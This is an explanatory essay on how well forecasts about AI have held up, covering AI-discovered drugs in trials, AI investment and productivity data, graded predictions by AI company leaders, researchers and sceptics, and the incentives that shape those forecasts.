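Drug companies began putting AI-discovered molecules into human trials years before GPT-6. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 molecules that had finished the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded. Of the ten that had finished the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four succeeded.

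The first-phase result is encouraging, because only 54% of drugs pass that phase in the industry estimates behind the usual 13.5-year development time. The second-phase result is close to the usual 34%, but with only four successes out of ten drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If both AI rates held and the later stages stayed the same, about 22% of drugs entering trials would reach patients instead of 12%, nearly doubling the number of medicines from the same trials. However, many of the early AI molecules acted on targets that researchers already understood, which makes success easier.

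Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is a stronger test because AI helped find both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, which Insilico and its collaborators published in June 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 in patients on a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the difference could shrink a lot in a larger trial.

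Whether any AI-designed drug has got further depends partly on what counts as AI. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in its final-phase trials. Chemists had found it using both physics simulations and machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts. No new drug clearly designed by AI had won approval by the end of 2025. In September 2026 Hall reported that AI had not sped up drug discovery nearly as much as it had sped up mathematics.

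### Spending on AI and productivity from AI

AI has clearly affected the US economy, but so far mostly through what companies spend on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated this effect using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. But this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. When an American company buys servers from abroad, the investment adds to GDP but the import subtracts the same amount, and Furman assumes that about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports.

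The rise in AI companies' share prices has also made Americans richer on paper, so they spend more. By one model's estimates, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6% and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, including the effect of this extra spending. Furman expects most of these changes to reverse if the boom ends. AI spending could still grow a great deal. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites a projection of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of about 3.6% of US GDP a year.

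This growth is not evidence that AI makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre raises GDP by the same amount whether or not anyone uses its chips. Furman leaves productivity out of the calculation and calls the signs of a gain so far "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small. They did most of their analysis in June, when most firms were not using AI very intensively, or at all. US productivity has been growing faster in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They still think AI will likely have large and lasting effects eventually.

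The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the gains have already begun. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In a J-curve, a major new technology lowers measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm takes five of its 100 employees off their normal work to redesign how it operates around AI. It sells less than it otherwise would, and the statistics don't count the redesign as output, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. Measured productivity rises later, when the redesign lets the firm produce more.

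Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, instead attributes 2025's gains to automation that companies bought during the Covid-19 pandemic, when workers were scarce, according to Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom* (2026). One good year isn't enough to show which explanation is right, because both involve investment that pays off after a delay and they differ only on which investment it was. The Federal Reserve economists' finding that most firms barely use AI favours Brusuelas's explanation, at least for 2025.

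A modest effect would not show up in national figures in any case. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) puts average US productivity growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since, and single years often differ from the average by a percentage point or more. If AI led every researcher to do 16% more work, technology would improve by about 1.4% a year instead of 1.25%, at least at first, according to the equation that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse used. The extra 0.15 points would be too small to distinguish from normal variation between years. Improvement at ten times the usual pace, or 12.5% a year, would be obvious.

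### How soon an effect should appear

Neither side expected much to show in these figures by the end of 2026. Dario Amodei's forecast for biology depends largely on powerful AI, which he expects between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and he expects cures for most major diseases no earlier than 2031. At the usual pace of trials and approval, a drug that entered human trials today would reach patients in about eight years, around the end of 2034. So the lack of an approved drug from GPT-6-generation models is almost no evidence about what those models can do for medicine.

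Economists who compare AI with earlier technologies expect an even longer wait. Factory electrification took about 40 years to produce its main gains. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, dates those gains to after 1914–17 and links them to looser regulation that let manufacturers experiment. The same lag after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put AI's main gains around 2062. The 20 to 25 years that office computers took would put them in the 2040s.

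AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because firms can adopt it over the internet without rebuilding anything. But Martin Baily of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that "companies don't change that fast", because change is expensive and risky and managers don't always understand the technology. Brainard (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy*, thinks AI could lift productivity growth for a decade or more, though its spread was still at an early stage. For several years, a large effect that starts slowly would look the same as a permanently small one.

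These delays don't help defend claims about the present, such as Jack Clark's claim that science is already moving faster than people can easily follow. Many mathematicians would agree with him, but laboratory scientists are more likely to report that they have a longer list of things to test.

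## How well past forecasts have done, and what forecasters stand to gain

The heads of AI companies have recently predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than most outsiders, though they usually expected advances too early. Their forecasts about cures and a century of scientific progress can't be judged yet because none of the predicted dates has arrived. They also stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on what people believe about AI, so their motives matter as well as their record.

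### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared what several groups had expected of AI with what had happened since early 2025. The general public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions about world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

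Todd was himself a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly about AI. These are the main numbers:

| Question | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
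| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's test | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, at the current rate of sales | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, so the equivalent gain for a model at 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

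Todd made only five formal forecasts, which he calls rushed, and they cover a short period. The questions also overlap. A general speed-up in AI would push scores in mathematics, programming and task length above the forecasts together, so five misses in the same direction may reflect a single error. Company leaders rarely forecast benchmark scores, so comparing them with a panel that does takes judgement.

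Todd has a stake in the result too, because he argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. He does report evidence against himself, though. His median forecast for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high.

His rule of thumb is also hard to apply to longer forecasts, because the six-month forecasts fit two different rules equally well. Leaders' forecasts may usually be up to a year too early, or things may usually take up to three times as long as leaders say. In June 2026, Dario Amodei expected powerful AI in one to two years. Under the first rule, it would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2029, while under the second it could arrive as late as mid-2032.

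### What AI researchers expected

The worst miss was about mathematics. In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Todd reports that their median forecast was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 28 years earlier, in September 2026, the same month that AI Impacts published the survey. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at only 7%.

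LEAP's experts came closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year, so a solution in 2026 would still have surprised most of them. Their estimates also varied widely, with a quarter of the experts putting the chance at around 81% or higher and another quarter at around 30% or lower, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

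Researchers have been moving their dates for human-level AI closer too. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median year in which they thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Year of survey | Median forecast | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

In eight years, the expected wait fell by 27 years. Forecasters who weigh the evidence properly should move their dates earlier about as often as later, so three revisions in a row towards earlier dates suggest that the first revisions were too small. The latest figure was also nearly two years old when it came out.

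These medians are uncertain in any case. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, instead of every task, the 2024 median was 2098, 56 years later than the median for tasks. The two dates should be close together, and the survey team isn't sure why they aren't. Only 10% of the researchers invited replied, and 1,580 were left for analysis (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. That could make the dates too late, but they could be too early if optimists about the field were more likely to take part.

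A median also does not show how likely researchers thought early dates were. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers put a 10% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2027. Their typical forecast was decades later than the company leaders', but they did not rule out the leaders' dates.

Researchers have also predicted some milestones too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked milestones from the 2016 survey and found that the experts had predicted six too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI had still not beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds*. The same kind of survey did well for several years and then missed by decades on mathematics. A good record is weaker evidence when the technology has changed as much as AI did after 2022.

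LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between August 2025 and May 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A small online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 suggests that opinion is now scattered. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, under a fairly loose definition, while 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

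### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 from another survey, whose 421 respondents mostly expected AI to advance quickly. Most had heard about the survey through a newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
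| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, but the forecasters greatly underestimated revenue and predicted more than three times as much public concern as there was. One of them, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had also slightly overestimated benchmark results and greatly underestimated revenue. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that people who watch benchmarks overrate how useful AI is.

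*AI 2027* has held up fairly well for such a detailed scenario. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2026 that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, a year's worth of the scenario takes 16 months. The scenario underestimated how much the biggest AI company would earn. It put the figure at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd. It was also wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and the survey the AI Futures Project uses to track public attention to AI showed no rise.

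The group had put the pace at about 65% in February, but not all of the rise since then reflects faster progress. For the later grading, it dropped its old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks. One of these was for SWE-Bench Verified, where the score was 74.5% against a forecast of 85%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo had found surprisingly slow progress. Forecasters who grade their own forecasts have to make many choices like this, and even if they make each one honestly, the total can still be flattering.

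The verdict on a forecast also depends on when it is checked. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, judged that AI revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had projected. It cited reports from that spring of over $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic. By Todd's figures, the two companies together reached $100 billion in July. The forecast would now count as a success if it referred to the whole industry, but not if it referred to a single company.

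### The leaders' forecasts that have come due

Graders who mark each prediction only as right or wrong are much harder on the leaders than Todd is. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, had given final verdicts on five prominent predictions by September 2026. It marked four as missed, including one each by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

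In March 2025 Amodei said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this false in the sense that matters, because the number of lines is a poor measure of who does the work. Intelligibberish, in *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), another anonymous scorecard, complains that the claim was quietly narrowed to Anthropic alone when the deadline arrived.

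Read narrowly, as a claim about Anthropic's own code, Amodei's forecast came true a year late. Infobae reported in October 2026, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, that the company had given this figure in a securities filing. September 2026 is 18 months after Amodei spoke, which is the outer limit of Todd's rule. There is no good evidence that the forecast has come true yet for the world's code, and it is even further from coming true if it meant that AI would do 90% of a programmer's job.

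Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could work out new insights. On an ordinary reading, he was right. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists several results from before the Millennium Prize problem was solved, including an OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Anthropic's Claude Fable found in July. OpenAI's official forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026, which Taylor quotes, was too low.

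A stricter reader could still object to the word "insights". The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding. But mathematicians had already used an idea from the unit distance result to settle another conjecture, so at least one of AI's solutions contained an insight people could use.

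Musk has done worst. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Taylor calls this forecast mostly false, while noting that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. By then models could answer more factual questions than anyone alive, but still failed at tasks that most office workers manage. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and would come in 2026 "for sure", a deadline that is now less than four weeks away. He announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, but in the same month Epoch AI published results in which none of six leading models met its standard for employees on any task. Because Musk's definition covers "anything", failure at one ordinary task is enough to refute his claim.

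Another forecast is nearly due. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the White House science office in March 2025 that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company cited Amodei's 2024 essay as its source, but the essay had said only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Amodei's own range is now mid-2027 to mid-2028, so he no longer seems to expect powerful AI by early 2027.

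### What the sceptics got wrong

Sceptics who predict that something won't happen soon risk less, and are usually right. Gary Marcus forecast that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had used in a bet with the researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor judges this correct and thinks AI could perhaps do one of them. But in 2025 Marcus also called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that AI would soon succeed in mathematics, and Schmidt turned out to be right. Marcus's earlier claim that deep learning was hitting a wall also proved wrong.

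Marking forecasts only as right or wrong hides how far off the sceptics were. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marks this forecast false, but a later OpenAI system solved one about nine months after the deadline. The median researcher was off by 28 years. Anyone who had planned around McLau's forecast would have been much better prepared than someone who had relied on the median researcher's.

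Some people who forecast a late arrival understood the trends very well. In 2020 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how fast the computing available to developers was growing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her report foresaw the AI boom, but its central date, in the 2050s, was about 20 years too late. That verdict is premature because AGI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so her forecast is only being compared with other forecasts. If the people who now expect AGI around 2030 are wrong, Cotra's date may look better again.

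### What forecasters stand to gain

Pontus Wärnestål, a design researcher at Halmstad University, says in Realtid's *AI-forskaren* that a company's valuation rises if it attributes enormous future value to its product. A higher valuation matters a great deal to Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, and to any company that has to raise billions for chips before it has earned that money. Predicting that superintelligence will arrive soon also helps with hiring.

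Forecasts can also shape rules. Anthropic included its early forecast date in policy recommendations to the White House, and a government that expects a "country of geniuses" within two years has more reason to act on them. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that even people who warned that dangerous AI was imminent helped AI developers, by giving them free publicity and convincing Washington that it had to have the technology.

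However, there are good reasons not to dismiss the leaders. They see models months before anyone else, and some of what they say goes against their own interests. A company that wanted only a high valuation would not ask for legal limits on how fast it can develop AI, as Amodei did in November, though such limits can also suit a company that is already ahead. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, whereas a company seeking hype would have had reason to overstate it.

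A listener can allow for motives with a standard rule from probability:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if it is true) / (chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and then a chief executive says it will. If the executive would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise their estimate only to 39%. If an insider with nothing to sell would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, hearing it from the insider should raise the estimate to 66%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a self-interested forecast is still some evidence, and why a leader's admission that progress has slowed would be much stronger evidence.

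The critics have interests as well. Yann LeCun runs a company that is building an alternative to language models. Marcus has a long public record of doubt to defend. Groups that study the dangers of AI get more attention and donations when the danger seems close, and academics who call AI a normal technology have built a research organisation around their view. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but it would be odd to discount only the chief executives' views for self-interest.

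### From benchmarks to the rest of society

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but distinguishes that prediction from the claim that AI will transform the world. A 2016 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton illustrates the difference. He predicted that within about five years computers would read scans better than any radiologist and the profession would be gone. AI did become widely used for reading scans, but Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

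Hinton now gives two reasons why his forecast about radiologists was wrong. Radiologists do much more than read scans, which he hadn't realised because he was thinking of one former student who did little else. And when scans get cheaper, hospitals order more of them. If AI lets each radiologist handle twice as many scans, hospitals will need fewer radiologists unless the number of scans at least doubles. A benchmark for reading scans would not have measured radiologists' other work or the growth in demand for scans.

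Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts show a similar split. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed his 2021 essay with him. In the essay, written before ChatGPT existed, he correctly predicted that developers would gain more by letting models work longer before answering than by making them bigger, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He also expected floods of AI propaganda to split Americans into separate internets by political belief, which did not happen, and new chip factories to open sooner than they did. He denies that he generally overrates AI's effects, pointing out that he expected hundreds of millions of chatbot users and there are billions. He was also right that AI would not visibly raise economic growth by 2026.

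The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018. Counting a partial success as half, it scored 57% overall. In an analysis of its forecasts up to 2024, it scored 75% on what AI companies and their products would do, 63% on research, and only 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Each of those last two groups had only four forecasts, so the gap could partly be luck. Most of the misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

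Forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public alarm, so moving every social forecast later or making it smaller would not fix these errors. Brundage expected AI to cause a very serious incident in 2025, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, but Taylor found no strong sign of one.

Most forecasts about faster science have not yet resolved. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI cuts years of research to days or weeks and develops new cancer cures on its own. One reader argues that the institute behind the survey misreported the answers to that question, so the figure may not be a true probability. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that economists and other experts surveyed in April 2026 thought the fastest scenarios could bring economic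 growth not seen since the Second World War.

A good record so far also can't show who is right about the longer term. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than people who expected them later. Matthew Barnett doubts that US economic growth will exceed 15% in any year up to 2029, but he expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about then. If he is right, people who believe that scenario and people who reject it will keep making similar successful predictions for another two or three years.
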